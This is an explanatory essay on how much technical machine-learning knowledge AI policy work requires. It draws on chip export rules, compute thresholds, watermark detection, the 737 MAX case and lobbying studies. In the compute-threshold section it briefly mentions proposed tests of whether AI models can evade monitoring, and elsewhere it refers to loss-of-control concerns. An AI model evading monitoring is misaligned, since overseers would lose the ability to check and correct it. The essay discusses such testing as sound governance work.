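# Do AI Policy Professionals Need Technical Machine-Learning Expertise?

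## What AI policy professionals do and what the dispute is about

AI policy is the work of deciding what governments and companies will do about artificial intelligence, including which systems a developer may release, what tests must come first, what the public is told, and who checks. Miles Brundage (2024), who managed a policy team at the AI company OpenAI when he wrote a guide to careers in the field, uses the term for both the study and the practice of "authoritative decision-making about AI", whether by a government or a company. AI policy professionals are paid to research, draft, implement or argue for such decisions.

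Most current AI systems use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Policy professionals and their career advisers disagree about how much technical understanding the job requires. Some think the field is short of technical expertise, meaning a working knowledge of how engineers build, test and run AI systems. That can range from following a research paper to training a model. Others think the shortage is of political skill, meaning the ability to get a decision made and carried out, which takes relationships, coalitions, timing, legal drafting and a sense of how institutions work.

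### Research, implementation and engagement

The dispute arises partly because "AI policy" covers jobs with little in common. Brundage sorts the work into research, implementation and engagement, and observes that people, teams and organisations tend to specialise.

Analysts at think tanks research policy problems and propose solutions. *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. In 2019, when few policymakers thought about AI at all, its researchers took up export controls, data protection and cybersecurity, so they were prepared when interest grew. They testified to Congress on how useful controls on hardware exports might be, and the center's founding director went on to advise the president. Christopher Parsons, who worked at an academic think tank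 before joining Ontario's privacy regulator, describes a daily routine of reading news, trade journals and specialist texts, with more intensive study whenever a new project began. Think tanks work quickly and often under pressure from funders, so an analyst may have to write something useful about a subject before mastering it.

Implementation starts once there is a rule to apply. The EU AI Office, which dates from 2024, is responsible for applying the European Union's AI Act, for example. In July 2026 it was recruiting "technology specialists" (EU Careers, 2026). Their tasks may include building tools and benchmarks that measure what general-purpose AI models can do, running the tests, and investigating possible breaches of the Act in teams with lawyers and policy experts. That same summer the office advertised separately for a lawyer in its regulation and compliance unit (EU AI Office,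 *Legal Officer*, 2026), so it does not expect one person to do both jobs. Much implementation work involves no engineering. According to Parsons, a junior government official mostly writes briefing notes and revises them through several rounds of comments, and superiors value accuracy over speed.

Engagement means dealing with the people who make a decision or have a stake in it. A lobbyist does this for a company or a cause. A legislative staffer listens to lobbyists and then has to win over other offices. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, the personal staff of a member of Congress handle everything from constituents' problems to a portfolio of policy areas, while committee staff specialise and draft more of the legislation.

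Hardly anyone on a House member's personal staff has time to work only on AI. In October 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is ...* (Irwin, 2026) reported that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to directly employ a staffer solely to work on AI. Nate Moran, a Republican, was about to hire the first. He wanted someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security, so candidates did not necessarily need AI expertise.

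These categories overlap in practice. A "trust and safety" team at an AI company, which deals with misuse of the company's products, does a lot of implementation and some research and engagement. Brundage also points out that where people work affects what they can know. Companies know most about the newest systems, and governments know most about which policies are feasible. Academics and non-profits can more credibly claim to be neutral, but they know less about both. A professor with excellent training in machine learning may therefore know less about an unreleased model than a company lobbyist without that training.

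### What "technical" covers

People who want to enter the field often ask Brundage what they should do if they are "non-technical". He dislikes the word, writing that nobody has defined it properly, that people often apply it in biased or inaccurate ways to colleagues from underrepresented backgrounds, and that it makes a person's skills sound fixed. He prefers to think of technicalness as a "messy cluster of skills", some of which nominally technical people are bad at.

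Brundage's list begins with the skill he calls most important, an intuitive sense of what current AI can do, which comes from a lot of experimenting with different systems. The next two are fluency in the jargon, which comes in degrees, and mathematics. General coding ability can start very low, with enough Python and command-line skill to install a program or connect to a model through its programming interface. Another skill is knowing the field: who is working on what, which problems are easy or hard, and how much engineering each would take. The last two are an understanding of the machine-learning literature and an understanding of machine-learning practice. Brundage lists them separately, and someone can read papers for years without ever seeing a training run go wrong.

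A person can easily have one of these skills without the others. A statistician may know all the mathematics but not what this year's models are good at, and a journalist who tries every new release may have the opposite gap. Brundage's advice follows from this, because returns diminish within each skill and a person who lacks one will usually gain a lot from learning its basics. In *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) report critics' complaint that American legislators cannot grasp how rapidly AI is changing if they never use it. That complaint concerns the first item on Brundage's list, which legislators can address without learning calculus.

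Rules about AI often use four technical concepts. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on the model's developer; the AI Act has one at 10^25 operations. A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Watermarking means putting a machine-detectable signal in AI output so that others can identify it as AI-made, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "watermark" more broadly to include visible marks.

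These definitions can be learned in an afternoon, but judging whether a particular evaluation measures the danger that worries a legislator takes far longer, and sometimes even specialists cannot do it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap," meaning that results on standard tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Hiring more experts may eventually narrow that gap, but a new hire is unlikely to give a policy team a quick answer.

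### Three questions that get run together

"Does AI policy need technical expertise?" can mean at least three things: whether an individual must have it to do the job, whether one more technical person would add more than one more political person, or whether a team or institution needs it somewhere, even if most of its members lack it. A person can consistently say no to the question about individuals and yes to the one about institutions, and much of the argument comes from people who are answering different questions but think they disagree.

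Whether an individual needs technical machine-learning expertise depends on the post. A technology specialist at the AI Office may have to run evaluations, while a legal officer there does different work. Nobody seriously argues that every AI policy professional must be able to train a model.

Parsons gives a good example of a team's need for technical expertise. He and some colleagues studied a Canadian police force's automatic licence-plate readers, starting with how the cameras worked and what follows statistically if a system reads 80 to 90 percent of plates correctly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the cameras scan 10,000 cars a day, read 90 percent of the plates correctly, and 10 of the cars are on a watch list. The system will catch about 9 of those cars, but it will also misread about 1,000 plates. If one in a hundred of those misreadings matches a plate on the list,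 the system will raise 10 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms will be wrong.

Parsons's group concluded from its technical analysis that the force had misjudged the effect on Canadians' privacy. Parsons thinks a policy adviser could have reached the same conclusion, but only by knowing computer vision and Bayesian statistics (the mathematics of updating a probability on new evidence) or by working with people who did. A team can therefore need this expertise without every member needing it.

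Some claims in the dispute concern whole institutions. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on legal definitions of AI agents, blames errors in those definitions on drafting processes that had no meaningful participation from computer scientists. It explicitly attributes this to institutional design, not to the drafters' competence. Including an engineer in the drafting would fix the problem and cost much less than retraining the lawyers, but engineers can be hard to recruit. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) judges that the EU AI Office is probably understaffed, with rigid hiring rules and salaries too low to compete for technical specialists.

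In Congress, the shortage extends to staff in general. Lenhart (2026) reports in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* that committees have just over half the staff they had at their peak in the early 1990s, and that with fewer subject experts, lobbyists heavily influence the text of bills and sometimes write it. This supports hiring more experts, but it also supports hiring more staff of almost any kind, and it applies to other areas, such as farm policy, as well as to AI.

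The remaining question is whether to add one more technical person or one more political person, which is the choice career advisers and funders actually face. The answer depends on who is already there, so an office with twenty engineers and no lawyer should hire a lawyer. Much of the debate instead compares research with advocacy, meaning direct work to persuade decision-makers. But plenty of AI policy research is legal or political and contains no machine learning, and an advocate may have a computer science degree. A finding that the field has too many researchers would therefore not show that it has too many technical people.

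### The main positions

One camp wants more technical people in AI policy. The position paper *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) argues for this, and 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* describes people with quantitative backgrounds as "badly undersupplied" in policy work. Some researchers want a separate field called technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) defines as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI.

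Another camp thinks the existing ideas are good enough but nobody is acting on them. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from mid-2026, the head of the think tank CeSIA argues that additional effort now does more good in advocacy than in research, and cites a count of about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in US AI governance. CeSIA does this kind of advocacy, and the author tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

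The third position is that modest technical literacy is enough for most jobs. Parsons describes the goal as "fluency as opposed to expert-level depth" and says a policy adviser should be able to hold a reasonable, perhaps basic, conversation with an engineer but need not be able to build or repair the system.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. 80,000 Hours holds two of them, arguing in the same guide that technical people are undersupplied and that many roles need less technical depth than people assume. Both can be true, because a skill can be scarce and valuable even at a modest level. The real conflict is over the next hire or grant, since money spent on a technical specialist can't also fund an advocate.

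### Why nobody has simply measured it

Nobody has a good way to compare what technical and political people achieve, because of how policy is made. Such a comparison would be the natural way to settle the dispute.

Brundage warns newcomers that fair credit, in the academic sense, is uncommon. Many policy documents list no authors, or name a policymaker who drew on the work of unnamed staff and outsiders. One person's contribution may be a small part of a much longer text. The CeSIA essay describes the same problem in advocacy: "There is no h-index for minds changed." The h-index is a standard score for how often other scientists cite a researcher's papers.

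Even perfect records of who wrote what would not show what would have happened without that work. CSET's researchers testified about export controls, and the United States later restricted chip exports. Perhaps the testimony mattered greatly, or perhaps officials worried about China would have restricted exports anyway. The CeSIA essay reports that 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. The increase is real, but AI also changed enormously over those years, so we can't tell from the count how much was due to advocates and how much to the news. Timing also affects whether work is useful. Brundage notes that a paper may be less useful in February than it would have been in January, so a failure may be weak evidence about the author's skills.

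Passing a policy also doesn't guarantee that it works. 80,000 Hours notes in its guide to government work that Congress passed major laws against the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, in part because the laws mainly addressed prescriptions while illegally produced fentanyl drove the increase. Someone who helped pass those laws succeeded in getting them enacted, but perhaps not in the more important goal of reducing deaths. It is also hard to tell whether AI policies work, and there is less history to go on. Bengio and colleagues find that many measures to help society withstand AI-related shocks still lack systematic evaluation.

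A straightforward comparison of people would also be misleading. Suppose a survey found that agencies with more computer scientists wrote better AI rules. An agency that can attract computer scientists probably also has more money, better managers and a minister who cares about the subject, and any of those could explain the better rules.

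## How technical knowledge affects a rule, from drafting to enforcement

A rule about AI begins when someone decides that a problem deserves attention. Someone then has to write the rule, with its definitions and numbers, and check whether companies obey it. In their position paper *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) argue that machine-learning researchers are needed at all three stages, which they call informing priorities, operationalising policies and enforcing compliance.

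### What the 2024 survey found

The group read five policy texts: the EU's AI Act, the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and two Chinese regulations, one on recommendation algorithms and one on synthetic media. They sorted the technical requirements into data, compute, models and output, and compared each with what published research made possible at the time.

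They found gaps in all four categories. The AI Act called for data sets that mitigate bias, but researchers had not agreed on how to measure fairness. American and Chinese texts required privacy safeguards, but nobody could reliably stop a language model from revealing personal information in its training data. Governments wanted developers to report large training runs but had no way to check whether a run was under way. Governments also wanted risk evaluations, but no evaluations existed for many risks.

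This is good evidence about the state of the tools in 2024, but weaker evidence that the drafters lacked expertise, because a drafter can know that a tool doesn't exist yet. The executive order asked officials to support the development of better techniques for labelling AI content, which suggests that its drafters did know. Legislators also sometimes deliberately require what engineers can't yet deliver, as the US Congress did in 1970 when it ordered deep cuts in car emissions. And some of the gaps aren't fundamentally technical. Statisticians have shown that several common definitions of fairness usually can't all be met at once, but they have no special authority to say which one a hiring system should meet.

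Parts of the survey are now out of date. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the European Commission later withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability that the paper uses as its main example of enforcement work. Some gaps have also narrowed. Reuel and colleagues described the supply of outside evaluators as underdeveloped, but by late 2026 one such evaluator, METR, was publishing estimates of how fast OpenAI's training was improving, and California had a law that lets officials verify companies' claims about risk. It is still hard to check how much computing power a developer has used and to design evaluations that predict real-world harm.

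### Chip export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to define "advanced". Its October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that met two thresholds. The first was a score of at least 4,800 for arithmetic speed, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists the second as a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips.

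Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives 4,992. Its transfer rate is exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, with the same arithmetic speed but a transfer rate of 400, so it needed no licence. CSET notes in its explainer on the controls that Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around this one parameter.

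The drafters had a sensible reason for the transfer-rate limit. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slower connections between chips should slow training. But engineers can reorganise the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a newer Nvidia chip whose transfer rate had also been reduced.

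In October 2023 the agency removed the transfer rate from the rule. According to BIS (2023), the revised rule covers any chip above the old performance threshold and adds a test of performance density, which is performance divided by the area of the chip. Export Compliance Daily puts the new thresholds at a score of 4,800, or a score of 1,600 combined with high density, and reports that officials said the rule would now cover the A800 and H800.

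The density test closes a loophole that a non-engineer might miss. Suppose a manufacturer cut the A100's design into three equal chips. Each would score 1,664, far below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could order three times as many. But each would have the A100's density, about 6.0 points per square millimetre against a limit of 5.92, so it would still need a licence.

The revision also clarified the unit of measurement. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which answers public comments on the first rule, one commenter points out that the 2022 text counted "operations" without defining the word. An engineer can count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation or two, and the choice halves or doubles a chip's score. Another commenter asked whether the rule covered internet routers. BIS agreed that the metric was ambiguous and rewrote it with help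 from its technical advisory committee, so that exporters could calculate the score from objective criteria. But in one reply, BIS mistakenly states that it had kept the transfer-rate parameter, which contradicts its own announcement.

Such mistakes matter because many people have to apply the text. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) estimated that the original chip controls would add 1,600 licence applications a year. The rule's definition of a supercomputer included a threshold of at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic (100 million billion operations a second) within 41,600 cubic feet. Exporters' staff have to work out whether a customer's machine meets that definition.

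None of this stopped a Chinese company from renting the same chips over the internet. The difficulty was legal. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS does not treat cloud computing as an export. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Representative Bill Huizenga's explanation of the idea during the debate, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," involved no engineering.

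The bill, as printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), covers access only where the Secretary of Commerce determines that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. So even if the bill became law, an official would still have to choose to use it. The bill must first pass the Senate. ModernAction's *Remote Access Security Act*, an undated bill tracker, lists it in the Banking Committee with no vote scheduled.

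Politicians can also decide to sell the chips. In the same debate Gabe Amo, a Democrat, complained that President Trump had rescinded a Biden-era rule on remote access without replacing it, and had loosened controls on sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In December 2025 Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. That chip scores more than three times the 4,800 threshold. An engineer can tell a president how powerful the H200 is and estimate what a Chinese laboratory might do with it, but better chip metrics would not have settled whether the sale was worth the risk. That judgment depends on trade, diplomacy and how much one fears China.

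### Compute thresholds

Export officials can at least examine a chip. Laws that regulate models by training compute rely on a quantity that outsiders usually have to estimate. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

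Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model above it has "high impact capabilities" and requires the developer to notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. But the estimate is well under half of the 10^26 threshold in California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, which therefore does not cover the model.

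This multiplication is easy, but knowing its limits takes expertise. The formula can mislead for designs that use only some of their parameters on each token, and it doesn't count later training in which a model practises tasks. A drafter who doesn't know this may write a threshold that two honest companies calculate differently.

It is harder to say whether compute is a good stand-in for danger, and a disclosure in December 2026 gave more reason to doubt it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a post that month on how AI companies might pace their progress. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, including some that set performance records. So a model can be among the best in the world and still fall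 below California's threshold.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could, on its own, miss capable models, because so much recent progress has come from better algorithms. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and it has recommended 10^25 since June 2026.

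David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected to that lower number a few days earlier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that the threshold would burden smaller developers and help richer laboratories, and gives a figure of roughly 10^27 operations for leading models. Anthropic's disclosure weakens that comparison but doesn't refute it, because it covers only "most" models and the largest may have used far more. Sacks could be right about small companies whatever the figure for Claude. A lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones, and legislators have to decide how many harmless models they are willing to include.

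Outside experts had also guessed wrong. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, who had published detailed estimates of the compute behind Claude, revised them downwards after the announcement. Nesov clearly knows how such models work but lacked Anthropic's records, and another engineer without them might have done no better.

One response is to measure something closer to ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses an OpenAI proposal to use pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the initial stage of training (lower is better). But Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because later training improved them. A limit on loss could push developers to do more of that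 later training, which carries its own risks.

Anthropic would instead combine tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to its own development, and would place independent evaluators inside the companies. This would track risk better than an operation count but would be far harder to administer. A lawyer can compare a declared operation count with 10^26, but deciding whether a model passed a monitoring test fairly takes someone who could have built the test. A legislature that chooses this approach will need to hire such people or depend on an organization that has them.

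### Watermarking

Watermarking is an example of a more ordinary problem, where a method works but does less than people assume. Biden's executive order asked officials to look for ways to authenticate content, label synthetic content and detect it, which are easily mistaken for a single task. Reuel and colleagues found in 2024 that researchers had made significant progress on watermarking, but that detecting AI content without a watermark remained difficult for text, images, audio and video.

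A language model writes one token at a time, choosing among many possible next tokens. In a typical text watermark, the developer uses a secret key to mark about half of those tokens as favoured at each step, and nudges the model towards them. A reader doesn't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens and check whether there are more than chance would produce.

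Watermark detection is much less reliable on short texts. Ordinary writing of 200 tokens should contain about 100 favoured ones, give or take 7 or so, so a text with 140 is not believably explained by chance. A 20-token post with 14 favoured tokens has the same proportion, but about 6 percent of human-written posts of that length would score at least as high. A platform that flagged posts at that score would wrongly flag nearly 60,000 of every million human-written 20-token posts. A policy adviser who knew only that "watermarking works" could easily write a social media rule that produced these errors.

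Since 2024 the gap has narrowed mainly because watermarks and labels are more widely used. Google watermarks the output of its Gemini models, and since September 2025 China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in file metadata. The old limits still apply in 2026 because they come from how watermarks work. Anyone running a freely downloadable model can leave the watermark out, and rewriting a text with a different model weakens the signal. Watermarks are therefore useful for identifying content from cooperative companies but much less useful against a determined fraudster.

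The AI Act makes some allowance for technical limits by requiring companies to make their marking of AI-generated content effective and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible". Someone at a regulator must then decide what is feasible, and a company's engineers will probably argue that very little is.

### Enforcement and the Boeing 737 MAX

Reuel and colleagues use an example from aviation to show what can happen when a regulator doesn't fully understand a technology. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The paper argues that engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not fully grasp the software's risks, so it was wrongly classed as low-risk and escaped closer scrutiny. The paper also mentions limited resources and industry pressure.

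The point about classification applies well to AI. AI laws also sort systems into tiers and reserve scrutiny for the upper ones, so a system mistakenly placed in a low tier can avoid the checks that would have revealed the mistake. A capable model that falls below a compute threshold is in much the same position as MCAS.

The MCAS case gives only limited support for hiring more technical people, because the FAA already employed many aerospace engineers. The agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development without ensuring that key FAA officials understood the change. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. Better engineers at the FAA might have asked sharper questions, but they would still have needed the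 correct documents and managers willing to delay an important aircraft.

Investigators who examined MCAS could explain how a single faulty sensor triggered it, but AI developers often can't explain a model's behaviour in that way. An AI regulator with every document may therefore still be unsure why a model behaved as it did. This strengthens the case for technical staff who can run their own tests, provided they also have the legal power to access the model.

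### Expertise borrowed from industry

Companies know the most about the newest models, so governments often have to get technical advice from them, and that advice may favor the companies' interests. In the extreme case, which economists call regulatory capture, an agency ends up serving the industry it oversees.

Reuel and colleagues see this danger in technical standards, which fill in the details of many AI laws. Companies supply most of the experts who write these standards. This is fairly harmless when everyone wants devices to work together, but less so when a standard determines what a company must spend on safety. Reuel and colleagues propose involving more independent researchers and civil society groups.

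California has tried to use companies' knowledge without relying on their word. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as leaving companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. This only works if those bodies can do this well, and the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Among the report's contributors, one author has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. Such moves don't prove bias, but they make it hard to find an expert with no connection to either the companies or the government.

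A draft federal bill written by Anthropic, which leaked in October 2026, is a more direct test. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who said that policymakers had wanted to see its ideas in legislative form. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Outside evaluators would check models, and the laboratories could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

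Critics called this weaker than a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI pointed out that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's wording on overriding state laws.

Bullock's objection is about who pays an auditor. It requires no machine-learning expertise, and people who have studied accounting scandals would recognise it immediately. An office with excellent AI engineers but nobody who thinks about incentives might have approved the evaluator clause, since the tests themselves could be sound.

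Industry advice isn't always obviously self-serving. According to IT之家, Anthropic expects the threshold of 10^25 operations to affect it more than most developers, because it believes it trains models more efficiently. Sacks sees the same proposal as an advantage for rich laboratories. Both could be right, because a rule can cover more of Anthropic's models and still do more harm to a start-up without a compliance department. To judge between them, a legislator would want to know how many small companies train models above the threshold and what compliance would cost each one. An independent engineer could help count the companies, and an economist could estimate the cost.

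## How political, legal and bureaucratic skill turns a proposal into a decision

Even a well-chosen compute threshold does nothing until someone writes it into a bill, finds a majority for it and gets a governor or president to sign. Some people who work on AI policy think the field mostly fails at this stage.

Firms that make DNA to order could screen each order for dangerous sequences, which would make it harder to build a pathogen with AI's help. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* points out that people have advocated this for years and that the US government's AI Action Plan mentions it, yet it was still not mandatory in mid-2026. Engineers can improve the screening software, but that won't make screening mandatory.

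### Counting researchers and advocates

The essay's figure of 3.6 researchers per advocate comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who headed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington. In 2025 he used the public websites of organisations working on US AI governance, with some help from LinkedIn, to count 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates. He classified staff mostly by job title, counting a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did.

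Green-Lowe left out government employees, most professors, people doing technical work on making AI safe, and anyone who seemed to want AI companies left alone. He also left out CAIP's own ten staff, because the main funders of AI safety had declined to fund the group and he expected its staff to need new jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1 to one. Researchers also do some advocacy themselves. If they all spent a tenth of their time on it, half as effectively as a professional advocate, he estimates the ratio would still be almost three to one. Reasonable adjustments therefore don't remove the imbalance, but he has not published the list of names, so outsiders can't easily check how he sorted them.

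Green-Lowe thinks the ratio is backwards because research is support work, which is worth little when the core team is small. A surveyor is a good hire for a crew of 1,000 builders, but a crew of two should hire another builder. Similarly, with the 56 or so advocates he counts, one more adds about 1.8 percent to what they achieve together. To add as much, another researcher would have to make them all 1.8 percent more effective, which would be hard for the 203rd researcher. With 5,600 advocates, a 0.018 percent improvement would be enough.

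This arithmetic depends on who belongs to the core team. Green-Lowe excluded government staff, but an official drafting guidance at the EU AI Office can use a paper even if no advocate delivers it. If 500 officials used the research as well, a new researcher would have to improve each person's work by only about 0.2 percent. Green-Lowe doubts that officials read much of it. He asks researchers which officials they have talked to this month, and whether any of those officials promised to do something differently. Those are good questions, but one can't answer them by counting job titles.

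He also ranks work by its distance from a decision. Persuading a politician is one step away, drafting a bill is two, and arguing about where a bill should set its compute threshold is three. That argument helps only if there is already a draft, an advocate and a willing politician. He lists eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but nobody had drafted in any detail.

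His list suggests a shortage of legal drafting as much as of persuasion. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter drew worldwide attention, but the signatories had no bill to give legislators. A proposal doesn't always need finished text, though, because legislatures often pass vague laws and leave an agency to work out the details.

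### The political-will argument and the replies to it

The head of CeSIA builds on Green-Lowe's count and describes political will in levels. At Level 0, a policymaker knows that serious people think there is a big problem. At Level 1, the policymaker is convinced that AI could threaten human existence, at Level 2 pushes for safety, and at Level 3 does so even when it means making sacrifices or standing alone. Forty members of Congress, about 7 percent, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and the head of CeSIA places them at Level 0 or 1 based on those discussions. The author counts roughly three members at Level 3, and estimates that at least a third of the policymakers the author has met in international forums have not reached Level 0.

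These stages combine a person's beliefs with their actions, which don't always match. A senator can vote to protect whistleblowers at AI companies without thinking that AI might end humanity. One commenter on the essay had never heard of anyone winning over a political operator by talking about superintelligence, but had succeeded by talking about terrorists using AI to make a virus. Another proposed eight stages that separate private concern, public statements and concrete action. These would be easier to measure, because outsiders can observe a speech or a bill but have to guess at a conviction.

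Other commenters questioned the premise that the field already knows what to ask for. One agreed that a fair number of researchers outside the top tier should move to advocacy, but doubted that current best practices are sufficient. The author replied that measures such as incident reporting would produce the evidence on whether they are. Another commenter worried about campaigning for tests that might not work on future systems that keep learning after release, a technical objection that more meetings with ministers won't resolve.

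One commenter, a professional advocate and former corporate lobbyist, defended one kind of research, the study of audiences and messages, because the wrong message can put people off. The commenter also doubted that changing policymakers' beliefs would achieve much unless donors and voters agreed.

One comment corrected the essay's evidence. The author had searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. The commenter had a language model read them all, and it found 108, about 7 percent, that raised loss of control or something similar. The author added this figure to the essay but maintained that fewer than 1 percent explicitly discussed extinction or human disempowerment. An advocate who had quoted the original figure to a well-prepared official could have lost some credibility.

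The essay also claims that technical people can learn advocacy. It attributes much of their reluctance to "learned helplessness around politics" and says that those who switch often do very well, especially when they work with colleagues who know how institutions work. This is one person's observation, and we don't know how many technical people tried advocacy and failed.

Like the head of CeSIA, Green-Lowe has a stake in the conclusion, since he led CAIP, which would have benefited if funders had moved money from research to advocacy. He is open about CAIP's failure to get funding. Both are also among the few people who have done enough of this work to describe it.

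### Governance researchers are often not technical

Even if both authors are right about the ratio, it is weak evidence about technical expertise, because Green-Lowe deliberately excluded technical safety researchers from his count.

His examples of research too remote from decisions make this clearer. They include an economist's forecast that AI will raise productivity by about 0.66 percent over ten years and a 73-page RAND paper on whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or geoengineering. If the people who wrote these became lobbyists, the field would lose very little machine-learning expertise. The ratio is a reason to hire more people who talk to decision-makers, but it doesn't show what those people should know.

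### What clients pay lobbyists for

The economists Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) studied that question in the much larger lobbying industry outside AI. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, they used federal records covering about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They called lobbyists specialists if at least a quarter of their work, by value, was on the same issue in every year they were active. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign, a rough measure that missed most of the lobbyists who had relatives in Congress.

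They then found that when members of Congress changed committees, the lobbyists connected to them tended to follow them to new issues. If clients hired a health lobbyist for knowledge of health policy, the lobbyist should have stayed with health when a friendly member moved to a defence committee. Connected pairs of lobbyists and politicians took up 17 to 77 percent more new issues in common than the average pair, depending on the statistical method.

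Politicians also seem more willing to listen to lobbyists from the opposite party who know the subject. Among the specialist lobbyists connected to a typical politician, about 26 percent came from the opposite party, compared with 17 percent among non-specialists.

Across some 191,000 reports filed by outside lobbying firms, fees were 3 to 5 percent higher when the team had a relevant specialist and 8 to 10 percent higher when it had a relevant connection. The average report was worth $63,200, so the premium for a connection was about $5,000 to $6,000. When Bertrand and colleagues estimated each experienced lobbyist's individual contribution, the connection premium mostly held up and the specialist premium disappeared.

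But the study defines specialists by how few subjects they lobby on, so they need not have any technical expertise. Someone who lobbies only on the federal budget counts as a specialist, while a nuclear engineer who lobbies on a dozen subjects does not. The study also found few people with technical training in the biographies at large lobbying firms, even where the firms lobbied on biotechnology or nuclear energy. A reactor company has its own engineers and may hire a lobbyist to get officials to listen to them. In that case, clients pay lobbyists little for expertise because it is easy to find elsewhere, which may not be true of AI expertise.

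Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separate contacts from knowledge more neatly. They measured how the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator changed when that senator left office. A senator's retirement makes the contact much less valuable without changing what the lobbyist knows about tax law. Revenue fell immediately by 24 percent and did not recover, and the drop was larger for those who had worked for more senior senators. According to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), the fall did not continue an earlier trend, and it also appeared in a small group of unexpected departures. This makes it unlikely that lobbyists were winding down their work along with their senators. In a summary of the research, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2010) put the loss at $177,000 a year.

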